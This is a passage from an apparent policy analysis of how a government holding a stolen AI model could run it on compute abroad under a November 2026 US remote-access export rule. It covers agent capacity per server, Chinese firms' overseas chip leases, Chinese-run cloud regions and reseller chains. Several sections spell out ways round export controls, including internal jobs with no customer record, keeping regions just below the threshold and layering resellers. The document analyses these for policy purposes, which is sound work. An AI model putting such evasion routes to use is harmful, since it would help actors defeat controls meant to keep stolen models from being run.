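| H200 (141 GB) | 94 | 47 | 6,200 | 94 | 5,500 |
| B200 (192 GB) | 41 | 41 | 1,600 | 41 | 4,600 |
| B300 (288 GB) | 27 | 27 | 3,700 | 27 | 5,700 |

A customer could run between 1,600 and 6,200 long-running agents at once without crossing the threshold. Most would get 20 to 30 tokens a second, though copies of the model that span several servers would be slower.

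The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the rule treats them alike, but H200s below the threshold can run more agents because each has 76 percent more memory. B200s run the fewest agents at 8 bits, although they are newer than both. TPP measures arithmetic, and a server running long conversations uses only a small fraction of its arithmetic capacity because it spends its time reading memory. Training uses much more of that capacity. For inference, a threshold in bytes of memory, or in bytes read per second, would more closely match what a customer can run.

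The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of 26,900,000 TPP, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, would have covered 93 eight-GPU B200 servers. The current limit covers 41. The old allowance applied to chips shipped to a buyer and would have renewed every January, while the current limit applies to the computing power a data center provides to covered companies and doesn't grow with time.

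Training runs are far above both. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. If these have the TPP of a B200, they total about 137 million TPP, more than eleven times the new threshold. Mistral trained the predecessor on 3,000 H200s, about four times the threshold. Neither was a frontier run by American standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is 132 times the threshold, and the largest American developers have already exceeded that size. A company that stayed under the threshold could still train, but slowly. A run that took three months on 3,800 chips would take almost three years on 333 of them, if nothing went wrong.

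### What changes the answer

**Model size.** Suppose the stolen model has five trillion parameters and needs twice as much working memory per token as Mistral Large 4. At 8 bits it takes up about 5,300 GB, which is too much for any eight-GPU server but fits easily in a GB200 rack, where 72 chips share fast connections. The four racks below the threshold could then run about 2,100 agents, compared with about 6,600 on Mistral Large 4, so a model five times larger reduces capacity by about two-thirds. Capacity doesn't fall further because each rack stores the weights only once, however many agents use them.

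Compressing a model from 8 bits to 4 nearly triples the number of agents a B200 server can run. Unsloth measured how often its compressed copies rank the same token first as the original model. The rate is 97.8 percent for a 605 GB file at 4 bits, 95.6 percent for a 378 GB file at 2 bits, and 90.6 percent for the smallest file, at 233 GB. The 2-bit file would fit on a single H100 server, with memory left for conversations.

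Unsloth ran these tests itself, and they compare single tokens. A different token is often harmless, such as a synonym, but an agent that writes 100,000 tokens with the 4-bit copy will differ from the original's first choice about 2,200 times, and a few of those differences could ruin a long task. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of widely used software for running models, recommends the predecessor's 4-bit version for contexts below 64,000 tokens. The conversations assumed here are longer, so the 8-bit columns are the safer guide for difficult work.

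If conversations average 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, ten times as many fit in memory, but each also needs a share of the chips' time. At a million tokens each, only three conversations fit on an eight-B200 server with the 8-bit weights. Models that reason at length before answering also take longer over each task. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes 100,000 tokens in just under an hour and a million in more than nine hours. In a day, the 41 B200 servers below the threshold would finish about 40,000 of the 100,000-token tasks or 4,000 of the million-token tasks, provided the agents trim their history to stay within 100,000 tokens.

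Models differ a good deal in how many tokens they use per task. Mistral claims that Large 4 uses 47 percent fewer than a competing model. If so, the same chips would finish nearly twice as many tasks with Large 4. A frontier model may need fewer attempts per task than either, which this calculation leaves out.

### A small team and a whole economy

An intelligence unit with fifty analysts, each using four agents at a time, would need 200 agents. Running them would take six B200 servers at 8 bits (48 chips, or 14 percent of the threshold) and two at 4 bits. A hacking unit that wanted 1,000 agents searching for software flaws day and night would need 27 servers at 8 bits, about 65 percent of the threshold. If no other covered customer were using the same data center, both units would stay under the threshold.

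A service for a whole economy is much harder to fit under the threshold. Suppose 100 million people each use 20,000 tokens of output a day, including the model's reasoning, for a total of two trillion tokens a day, or 23 million a second. At the cautious speed of 1,140 tokens a second for each server, this would take about 160,000 B200s, or 490 times the threshold. At the speed NVIDIA claims, it would take about 2,600, or nearly eight times the threshold. Both estimates assume demand is spread evenly over the day, and uneven demand would require more chips.

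Based on the same two speeds, a data center that stays within the threshold could serve about 200,000 people who use the model for long tasks, or about 11 million who mostly have short chats. That could be enough for the civil service of a large country or the whole population of a small one.

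## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips outside China

Chinese technology companies have rented AI chips abroad by the thousand, and in one reported case by the hundred thousand. All the known customers are commercial, and no public evidence suggests that any of them ran stolen weights. But their leases are the best available evidence on whether a customer from a restricted country can get the chips.

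### Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had leased about 100,000 advanced AI chips from the American cloud company Oracle. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Tencent signed the five-year lease earlier in the year for capacity at several Oracle data centers in Southeast Asia, and that the deal is worth about $7 billion, with about 30 percent due upfront. Reuters summarized the report in *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (The Straits Times, 2026) but could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

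Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips the deal covers or which countries they are in. Tom's Hardware, in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, calculated a price of about $1.60 per chip per hour, 43 percent below the August price of a one-year H100 contract. The low price suggests the chips are older models such as the H100 or H200, unless one of the reported figures is wrong.

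It is also unclear what Tencent wants the chips for. Anews' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US Oracle amid escalating AI race* (2026) mentions the AI agents that Tencent is adding to WeChat, which has more than 1.4 billion users. Running these agents would be inference, but Anews does not report that they will run on Oracle's chips. The Financial Times says that Chinese companies use data centers in Southeast Asia especially for training, which Chinese chips cannot yet do well enough. A customer with a five-year lease can also switch between training and inference.

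An earlier Tencent deal was less visible to the public. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was the customer behind more than $1.2 billion of contracts at Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, for much of its stock of 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300). The chips are in Japan and Australia, both close American allies. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* quotes the newspaper's finding that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. In a 2025 filing, Datasection disclosed the price of a three-year B200 contract but not the customer's name. Datasection may have known that Tencent was the customer, but the public learned this only because people familiar with the deal talked to the newspaper.

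ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba are the biggest customers of Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Financial Times. Nobody has published the total size of their leases. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* had already described ByteDance as having "unfettered access" to GPUs outside China through various clouds. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese AI company, also leases a lot of computing power in China and abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but the amount, locations and purpose are not public.

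Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) reports that about 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity comes from remote data centers, in Malaysia and elsewhere. It does not identify the research behind this figure, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

### Moonshot in Thailand and Europe

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is the one customer for which the sources distinguish training from inference.

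On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell systems, and separately of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes the post. The Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, merges the two claims, so that Moonshot appears to have used its own servers in Thailand. The difference matters because buying the servers would probably have involved a breach of export controls, while most lawyers thought that using somebody else's was allowed.

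Kratsios did not publish his evidence, the number of chips or the name of the data center. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately respond. Part of the accusation has some independent support. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* reports that three people familiar with the matter said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, but this does not establish where the chips were.

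Moonshot's talks about renting chips in Europe are the clearest case of a Chinese company looking for foreign chips to run a finished model. CNBC reported in early November that Moonshot had discussed renting Blackwell chips from neoclouds with data centers there. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) gives a full account of the CNBC story, which relied on four unnamed people. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to serve its model to users, and a third knew of interest in training as well. One said the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more chips. None said Moonshot had closed a deal.

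The inference explanation is believable because Moonshot was visibly short of capacity. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* reports that the company paused new subscriptions in July to keep serving existing users.

One of CNBC's sources also described a proposal to charge Moonshot 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States banned such deals. At least some European providers kept negotiating with Moonshot after the White House publicly accused it of misusing Nvidia chips. The surcharge would also give an honest Chinese company a commercial reason to hide its nationality, apart from any legal one.

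### Large tenants and small ones

The table compares the rentals of known size with the estimate from the previous section for an intelligence unit of fifty analysts.

| Customer | Chips | Multiple of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent at Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | 132, if H100s or H200s | Unknown |
| Tencent at Datasection, Japan and Australia | Much of 15,000 Blackwells | Up to 45, if B200s | Unknown |
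| Moonshot, talks in Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwells | 24 or more, if B200s | Mainly inference |
| Fifty analysts (estimate) | 48 B200s | 0.14 | Inference |

Moonshot needed 8,000 chips because it has many users. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Even 64 H100s would reach only about 8 percent of the threshold.

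Journalists find out about billion-dollar leases because bankers, brokers and rival bidders know about them. A rental of 48 chips involves few people and little money, so it would probably never make the news. News reports can therefore show that large rentals happened, but a lack of reports about small government rentals is almost no evidence that there weren't any.

Some Chinese customers have obtained chips inside China. Moonshot appears to have agreed to rent 32 servers with B300s there, where Nvidia may not sell them, according to documents obtained by Bloomberg. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If the servers have the usual eight chips each, the deal would cover 256 B300s, more than enough for an intelligence unit. Smuggled hardware is expensive, though. According to the Tom's Hardware article that mentions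 MiniMax, a B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October. At late November rental prices, $2.8 million would pay for eight B300s abroad for more than five years.

### Carrying data on disks

A customer also has to get its files to the rented server. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data to use on servers there. This is a single newspaper's account, and it describes training data rather than model weights.

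Carrying data on disks makes sense for training because the files are so large. Sending a petabyte of video and text over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three months, while the 8-bit weights of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take about two and a half hours. Somebody who only wants to run a finished model doesn't need to carry disks, so customs checks on them would do little to prevent this use of rented chips.

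### Washington and Nvidia before the November rule

In May 2026 the Commerce Department acted against chip sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. GMA News' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* describes this as closing a possible loophole that the department had opened a year earlier. The action made renting more important, because a subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy a server could still rent one.

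In late July, a few days after Kratsios made his accusation about Moonshot, BIS enforcement staff began compiling one list of countries where black markets move Nvidia chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays this from Bloomberg and describes remote access as legal at the time. That description seems to conflict with BIS's claim in November that some of these rentals had broken the rules since 2023. A list of countries might help officials decide where to require licences, but it does not identify individual tenants.

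In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, through its sales and regional teams, and applied it only to new deals. It has not publicly confirmed or denied the limit. One Singapore-based group told the newspaper that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", so the limit could force some data centers to cut back.

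A limit of this kind is a problem for providers built around Chinese customers, but it doesn't stop a small tenant from renting chips. A data center with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, about a hundred times what the fifty analysts need.

Nvidia also cut the number of Asian buyers it authorises by more than half and now requires Southeast Asian providers that want partner status to use its tracking software. According to the Financial Times, the shorter list pushed more Chinese companies towards leasing chips.

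Citing three people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chip capacity abroad before Washington could stop them (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with Chinese customers, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching big providers in Southeast Asia. A government that had stolen a model, or expected to, would have had the same reason to book early, though nothing suggests that one did.

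### The market after 19 November

Nvidia and its manufacturing partners went further than the rule required. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The article, reprinted by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, cites three sources who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News cites a person familiar with the matter who said there was a mechanism for eventually releasing the shipments but gave no date.

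The halt affects everyone who was waiting for new servers in those countries, including American customers. Firmus, an Nvidia-backed neocloud, is developing two data centers in Malaysia for OpenAI and has agreed to rent chips in Southeast Asia to Meta. But data centers keep the chips they already have, and a small inference customer could use those.

Existing providers with large Chinese customers are also struggling with the 90-day deadline for a licence. An executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. The uncertainty has already hurt some large deals. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but some of its bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop out.

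A small Chinese company openly renting from a data center that also serves ByteDance could lose access along with the larger tenants, especially if BIS decides that all covered customers at a site share one threshold.

The measure most likely to affect small customers came from the companies that sell the chips. CNBC reported on 26 November that they had told neoclouds to exclude Chinese companies entirely if they wanted to keep buying. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, points out that this goes further than Nvidia's earlier limit, because it applies even if only part of a provider's capacity goes to Chinese companies. A provider that needs new chips therefore has as much reason to refuse a Chinese customer renting one server as one renting a thousand.

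This zero tolerance is a commercial warning that sellers could relax when they have unsold chips, and it has little effect on a neocloud that is not planning to expand. It also works only if the provider recognises the customer as Chinese, and the risk of losing its chip supply gives the provider a reason to check but also a reason to avoid finding out. The warning covers only Chinese companies, so it does nothing to stop a customer working for Russia or Iran.

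Spare capacity may make providers less cautious. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity and so has an interest in publicising price movements. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers.

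A 7 percent drop is small after a year in which the price had risen from $4.55, and it is hard to separate the rule's effect from ordinary movements in a tight market. The price hardly matters to a government, since 48 B300s at $7.19 an hour each would cost about $3 million a year. A provider with empty racks would probably welcome a customer who appeared to be neither Chinese nor in need of a licence.

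Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Import figures could help officials detect smuggling by showing when chips have disappeared from a site, but officials couldn't tell from either figure who is logging in. Six eight-chip servers draw roughly a tenth of a megawatt, which would be too little to notice in a large data center's total.

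Beijing has threatened countermeasures over the new restrictions, but Leon gives no details in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. China needs foreign rentals partly because of its own government's decisions. About 600,000 H200s, roughly 790 times the threshold in the November rule, are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has withheld approval for large imports of the chip, which the United States now licenses case by case.

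## Overseas data centers run by Chinese cloud companies

Some of the Chinese companies that rent chips abroad also run data centers there and sell computing power to others. A Chinese government agency with a stolen model would not face a foreign company's checks at these sites, because the operator answers to Beijing. Company announcements are good evidence of where the sites are and when they opened, but poor evidence of which AI chips they contain.

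### Where the sites are

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, which are clusters of sites in one area, and availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power supply. TechNode Global (2025) reported in September that Alibaba Cloud had 91 zones in 29 regions. By June 2026 Alibaba Cloud counted 105 zones in 32 regions. Both totals include China, which had 14 of the 29 regions according to *Alibaba Cloud plans expansion into Europe, South America*, Briefly's digest of a trade article. If the three newer regions are all abroad, 18 are now outside China.

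Alibaba's largest base in Southeast Asia is Malaysia, where it has five data centers, including two in a new region in Johor. It also has five in Japan, where the fifth opened only months after the fourth (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Its Paris region, which has two zones, opened on 17 June 2026, adding to older regions in Germany and the United Kingdom. Alibaba opened a region in Mexico in early 2025 and a second data center in Dubai that October (Dubai Media Office, *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai*). In autumn 2025 it also planned data centers in Brazil, the Netherlands and South Korea.

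Alibaba's June announcement does not give the number or make of the AI chips at any of the new sites, so their capacity for running a large model is unknown. The number of zones does not show whether a site has AI chips, because a zone can consist entirely of ordinary servers for websites and databases. Alibaba now sells access to its Qwen models in Japan and plans to launch services for AI agents in Malaysia and Europe in the second half of 2026. Those services need AI chips, which suggests there are some in these places, though a request from Tokyo could in principle be processed in another country.

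Alibaba's competitors have expanded in many of the same places. Tencent Cloud has regions in Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo, and in February 2025 it announced its first data center in Saudi Arabia. Huawei Cloud opened a region in Riyadh in 2023 and one in Cairo in 2024. In 2024, ByteDance planned to spend about $2 billion on an AI hub in Malaysia, including larger data centers in Johor. As with Alibaba, the opening of a region does not show how many AI chips it contains.

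### An operator that answers to Beijing

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has argued that the law does not reach its subsidiaries abroad. Even if that is right, the parent company, its senior managers and most of its engineers are in China, so the company would find it hard to refuse a security agency.

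Under the November 2026 rule, chip sellers rely on a data center's own records of its customers. An operator that is helping the customer can falsify those records. There may be no customer on record at all, because a cloud company can run a job on its own machines as an internal project, without a contract or an invoice. An outside auditor would then have to distinguish that job from the company's normal business, which already includes running large language models.

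The company would still have reasons to avoid the job. Alibaba is trying to persuade French and Japanese businesses that their data is safe with it, and the discovery of a stolen American model in its Paris data center would probably end that effort. Local staff might also notice the job and talk about it. These risks might lead the company to ask the agency to use a site in China instead, but they would give it no reason to tell the American developer.

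The site also remains subject to the host country's law. French police can search a building in Paris with a judge's approval, whoever owns it, and a host government can demand records, cut off the power or close the site. A Chinese agency would therefore be safer using a site in a country that doesn't share much intelligence with Washington, which makes Alibaba's European and Japanese sites less attractive to it.

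### New chips for a Chinese operator

For new chips, an older rule matters more than the November one. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that a seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country, even if the company itself is elsewhere. This covers Alibaba's subsidiaries in Malaysia and France. Using a Hong Kong company does not avoid the requirement, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes.

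The requirement dates from 17 November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different section of the regulations, and when BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, some exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. A year later, in May 2026, BIS said the requirement had applied all along.

Unlike the November rule, this requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP minimum. A seller needs a licence for even a single advanced chip unless one of a few exceptions applies. The requirement therefore covers the 48 B200s that a unit of fifty analysts would need, although they fall far below the November threshold. In Malaysia and the four other countries that the November rule singles out, the country-based licence requirement also applies.

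Readers have to infer from the wording of Section 744.24 how the November threshold applies to a Chinese company's own data center. The section counts computing power that a data center provides "to or for" covered companies, and the operator is itself a covered company. If the computing power that Alibaba uses for its own products counts, a large site could pass the threshold without any outside Chinese customers. If only outside customers count, a Chinese company could escape the threshold by owning a data center instead of renting space in one. BIS probably didn't want that result, and "to or for" is broad enough to include a company's own use.

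Whether BIS would count a Chinese company's cloud regions together as "linked data centers" depends on how they connect. Alibaba Cloud's customer documentation page *Regions and zones* describes zones in the same region as connected by fast links and zones in different regions as completely isolated. On that description, BIS would probably count the two data centers in Johor together, but not Johor and Paris. Alibaba could then keep several regions each just below the computing power threshold, and separate copies of a model could run in all of them.

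### Chips already installed

A Chinese operator may have American chips abroad that it acquired legally. Before 17 November 2023, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company did not need this licence, and Nvidia's H100 had been on sale for about a year by then. More chips may have arrived between May 2025 and May 2026, when some sellers were unsure whether the licence was still required.

In May, BIS chose not to disrupt these sites. Its guidance allows "bona fide operators" of data centers that otherwise follow the rules to keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". A company running a stolen model for an intelligence service would be very unlikely to qualify as a bona fide operator. But BIS would first have to learn about the model, and the guidance does not require operators to report how their chips are used.

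The November rule sets a stricter deadline, giving large sites 90 days to get a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift. A Chinese operator that bought its H100s legally in 2023 and has not changed how it uses them could reasonably ask which rule it would break by continuing without a licence.

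The threat of future export restrictions is serious for a Malaysian company that plans to buy more Nvidia chips every year, but weaker for Alibaba, which already needs a licence for every advanced chip. BIS could still put Alibaba's cloud business on the Entity List. Alibaba would then also need licences for the American processors, network equipment and software behind its ordinary services.

Huawei has much less left to lose because BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019 and added a number of its overseas cloud companies in August 2020. A listing makes expansion harder but does not close a foreign business, and Huawei kept opening cloud regions abroad after those listings.

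None of these measures physically removes chips from a data center. BIS has officers in cities such as Singapore and Dubai who check what happened to exported items, but they rely on the host government's cooperation to enter the facilities.

### Servers leased from a local owner

A Chinese cloud company can also add servers owned by a local company to its foreign network. The US requirement that applies then seems to depend on who controls the servers. If the owner hands them over to Alibaba's staff to run, the chips have a new end user with a Chinese parent, and the owner would probably need a licence even for one server.

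If the local owner keeps the machines and Alibaba uses them over the network, both the November threshold and the older rule's test apply. The older test is whether a covered company uses more than half of the data center's computing power.

A small Chinese tenant is easier to accommodate in a large data center than in a small one. If a Mexican company ordered 80 B200s and planned to let Alibaba use 48, the seller would need a licence because Alibaba would get 60 percent of the chips, even though 48 is only 14 percent of the November threshold. If the company ordered 1,000 and planned to let Alibaba use 48, Alibaba's share would be under 5 percent, and neither test would require a licence unless other covered customers used at least 286 more.

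The legality of the second arrangement doesn't depend on what Alibaba runs on its 48 chips. The Mexican owner would know that its customer was Alibaba and could truthfully report that to the chip seller. But it couldn't know whether Alibaba was using the servers for its own customers or for a Chinese ministry unless Alibaba told it.

### Chinese-made chips abroad

A Chinese operator could avoid Nvidia's supply chain by installing Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series or Alibaba's Zhenwu. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies* reports that Alibaba brought a cluster of 10,000 Zhenwu chips online in early 2026, but the cluster is in Guangdong, in southern China.

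The best-known plan to put many Ascend chips abroad became a diplomatic embarrassment. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would deploy 3,000 Ascend units by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement the next day. It is uncertain how many units were installed, but the withdrawal suggests that a government that depends on American trade would rather not publicize such a project.

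The chips would be good enough for a modest inference job. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, has 128 GB of memory and reads it at about 3.2 trillion bytes a second, compared with 192 GB and 8 trillion for a B200. On the earlier assumptions about Mistral Large 4, sixteen 910Cs could hold the 8-bit weights and about 105 agents with 100,000 tokens each. Two such groups, or 32 chips, would be enough for the fifty analysts. Each agent would get perhaps 18 tokens a second, against 30 on B200s, and the links between the chips could slow it further. Engineers would also have to adapt the code that runs the model, because Ascends do not use Nvidia's software, but Chinese AI companies already do this for their own models.

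The US government claims authority over these chips too. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS warned that using Chinese-designed advanced chips, including Ascends, "risks violating" US export rules, and told companies to ask their supplier whether it had all the necessary authorisations (summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The legal basis is that the chips were probably designed or made with American software or equipment, which can bring a foreign product under the EAR wherever it is. If BIS is right, Ascends would presumably also count towards the November threshold, which about 960 of the 910C would exceed.

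The warning could deter a Thai or Emirati data center that also wants Nvidia chips, since the data center could lose access to them, but it gives Huawei no new reason to hold back. Beijing, though, would gain little by putting Ascend chips abroad to run a stolen model, because the same chips can run it in China, out of reach of foreign police. A foreign site with Chinese chips makes more sense as a favour to another government.

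### Governments that tolerate evasion

A host government may not know that a Chinese company is running a stolen model in its country, or it may know and choose not to act. It could also take part, and such help would be most useful to Russia or Iran, which have no large cloud companies with data centers around the world.

BIS threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion but has not committed to any of them. Penalties on a whole country, such as import restrictions or a lower export control status, would be difficult to use. Malaysia, for example, sells electronics to American companies and is due to host data centers for OpenAI, so either measure would hurt American businesses as well as the Malaysian government.

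BIS would also need evidence that a government had tolerated the misuse. Malaysia's planned disclosure of GPU imports could reveal that smuggled chips are missing from a site, but it wouldn't reveal chips that stay there and run a model for the wrong user. The threatened penalties are therefore better suited to hardware diversion than to covert hosting.

The penalties are least likely to deter governments already under a US arms embargo, because BIS already restricts their access to advanced chips. Those governments therefore have few American chips to lend. A friendly country with many of them, such as one in the Gulf, has much more to lose by hosting a stolen model for Russia or Iran. Chinese chips weaken this protection, because an embargoed government could buy a few dozen Ascends from a Chinese supplier willing to risk American sanctions.

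## Resellers, subleases and hosted servers: who the customer really is

The Chinese cloud companies and friendly governments discussed so far would know whose model they were hosting. An ordinary commercial data center might not, because there can be several companies between it and the person who logs in. Reporters and investigators have traced a few of these chains and found how a customer's identity got lost, or how people who knew it went ahead anyway. Nobody knows how many chains went unexamined, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

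### From chip maker to user

Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Aivres. A buyer, perhaps a telecoms company or a neocloud, orders the servers. If it has no suitable building, it rents space, power and cooling, which is called hosting or colocation. A cloud operator, often the buyer itself, runs the machines and rents them out. Some of its customers are resellers, which rent capacity in bulk and sell it under their own name. A large tenant may also sublet servers it doesn't need.

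| Company | What it ordinarily knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server maker bought the chips, and often for which buyer | Where the servers go after delivery |
| Server maker | The buyer's name, address and declared use | Who rents the servers |
| Building owner | Who leases the hall and how much power it draws | Who logs in |
| Cloud operator | The tenant's account, payments and network addresses | Whether the tenant is the real user |
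| Reseller | The user's account and payments | Whether the user works for somebody else |

An operator sees a reseller as one account, whether the reseller has one user or a thousand. The reseller is the only company that deals with the user directly, and it is often the smallest in the chain, with few compliance staff and little to lose from angering the US government.

Under the November 2026 rule, the data center is expected to screen its customers. But with hosted servers, one company may own the building and another the machines inside it, and the building's owner may never touch the machines.

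Governments also lose track of servers. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating servers, probably containing Nvidia chips, that had gone on to Malaysia. The minister in charge said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination (Fortune, 2025).

### INF Tech's servers in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one chain from end to end. Three outlets that retold its investigation agree on most of the details, but their agreement is not independent confirmation.

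Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese server maker Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military, but the listing does not cover Aivres, which is an American company.

In mid-2024 Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200s, about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for roughly $100 million. Fudzilla reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up a customer for them. That customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care and was founded by a Fudan University professor.

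PC Gamer writes that the chips reached China, but Tom's Hardware reports that the Indonesian company operates them in Jakarta and that lawyers consider the arrangement legal. The second version fits the rest of the story better, since a telecoms company has little reason to buy servers for a tenant and then ship them to China.

Everyone in this chain knew who the customer was. The server maker had found INF Tech itself, and no rule clearly required it to act on that knowledge. The November 2026 rule would change this. The 32 racks total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and a seller that arranges the tenancy could hardly claim not to know about it. If INF Tech had rented a single rack in a building with no other Chinese tenants, it would have used about a fifth of the threshold and still had 72 chips, more than the 48 that the unit of fifty analysts would need.

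### Megaspeed's owners and its customers

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It has been accused of sending chips to China, but this has not been proven.

Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), a Reuters background piece, draws the company's history from its business filings. Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Megaspeed as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors.

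Megaspeed's corporate filings were a poor guide to who ran it. They list another Singapore company, Swiftdata, as its only shareholder, and the same two Singaporeans as the only officers of both companies. When a reporter visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, an interior design firm seemed to occupy it, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing either company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

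Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left Megaspeed's board in 2023, but American agents who interviewed her in June 2025 describe her as chief executive at the time. Megaspeed says she left the company that August. A chief executive does not have to be a director, so the filings were not necessarily false, but anyone who screened Megaspeed in early 2025 by checking its list of directors would have missed her. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's government has since called her one of the company's key controllers. Police there warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role.

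Megaspeed's main known customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, was much easier to identify. Corporate records link Apex, a Singapore company, to Alibaba through a Cayman Islands holding company. In an agreement of 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex as security for its contractual obligations. Malaysian records still listed the pledge as active on 11 November 2026.

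Reuters has also reviewed 110 internal entries from 2024 and 2025, covering about $13.3 billion of contracts, deposits, loans and amendments, some of which overlap. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the largest. Apex agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million per module or system. These deposits were about as large as the cost of the hardware, since Megaspeed's own price for 249 newer Blackwell modules was about $3.2 million each, before extra components.

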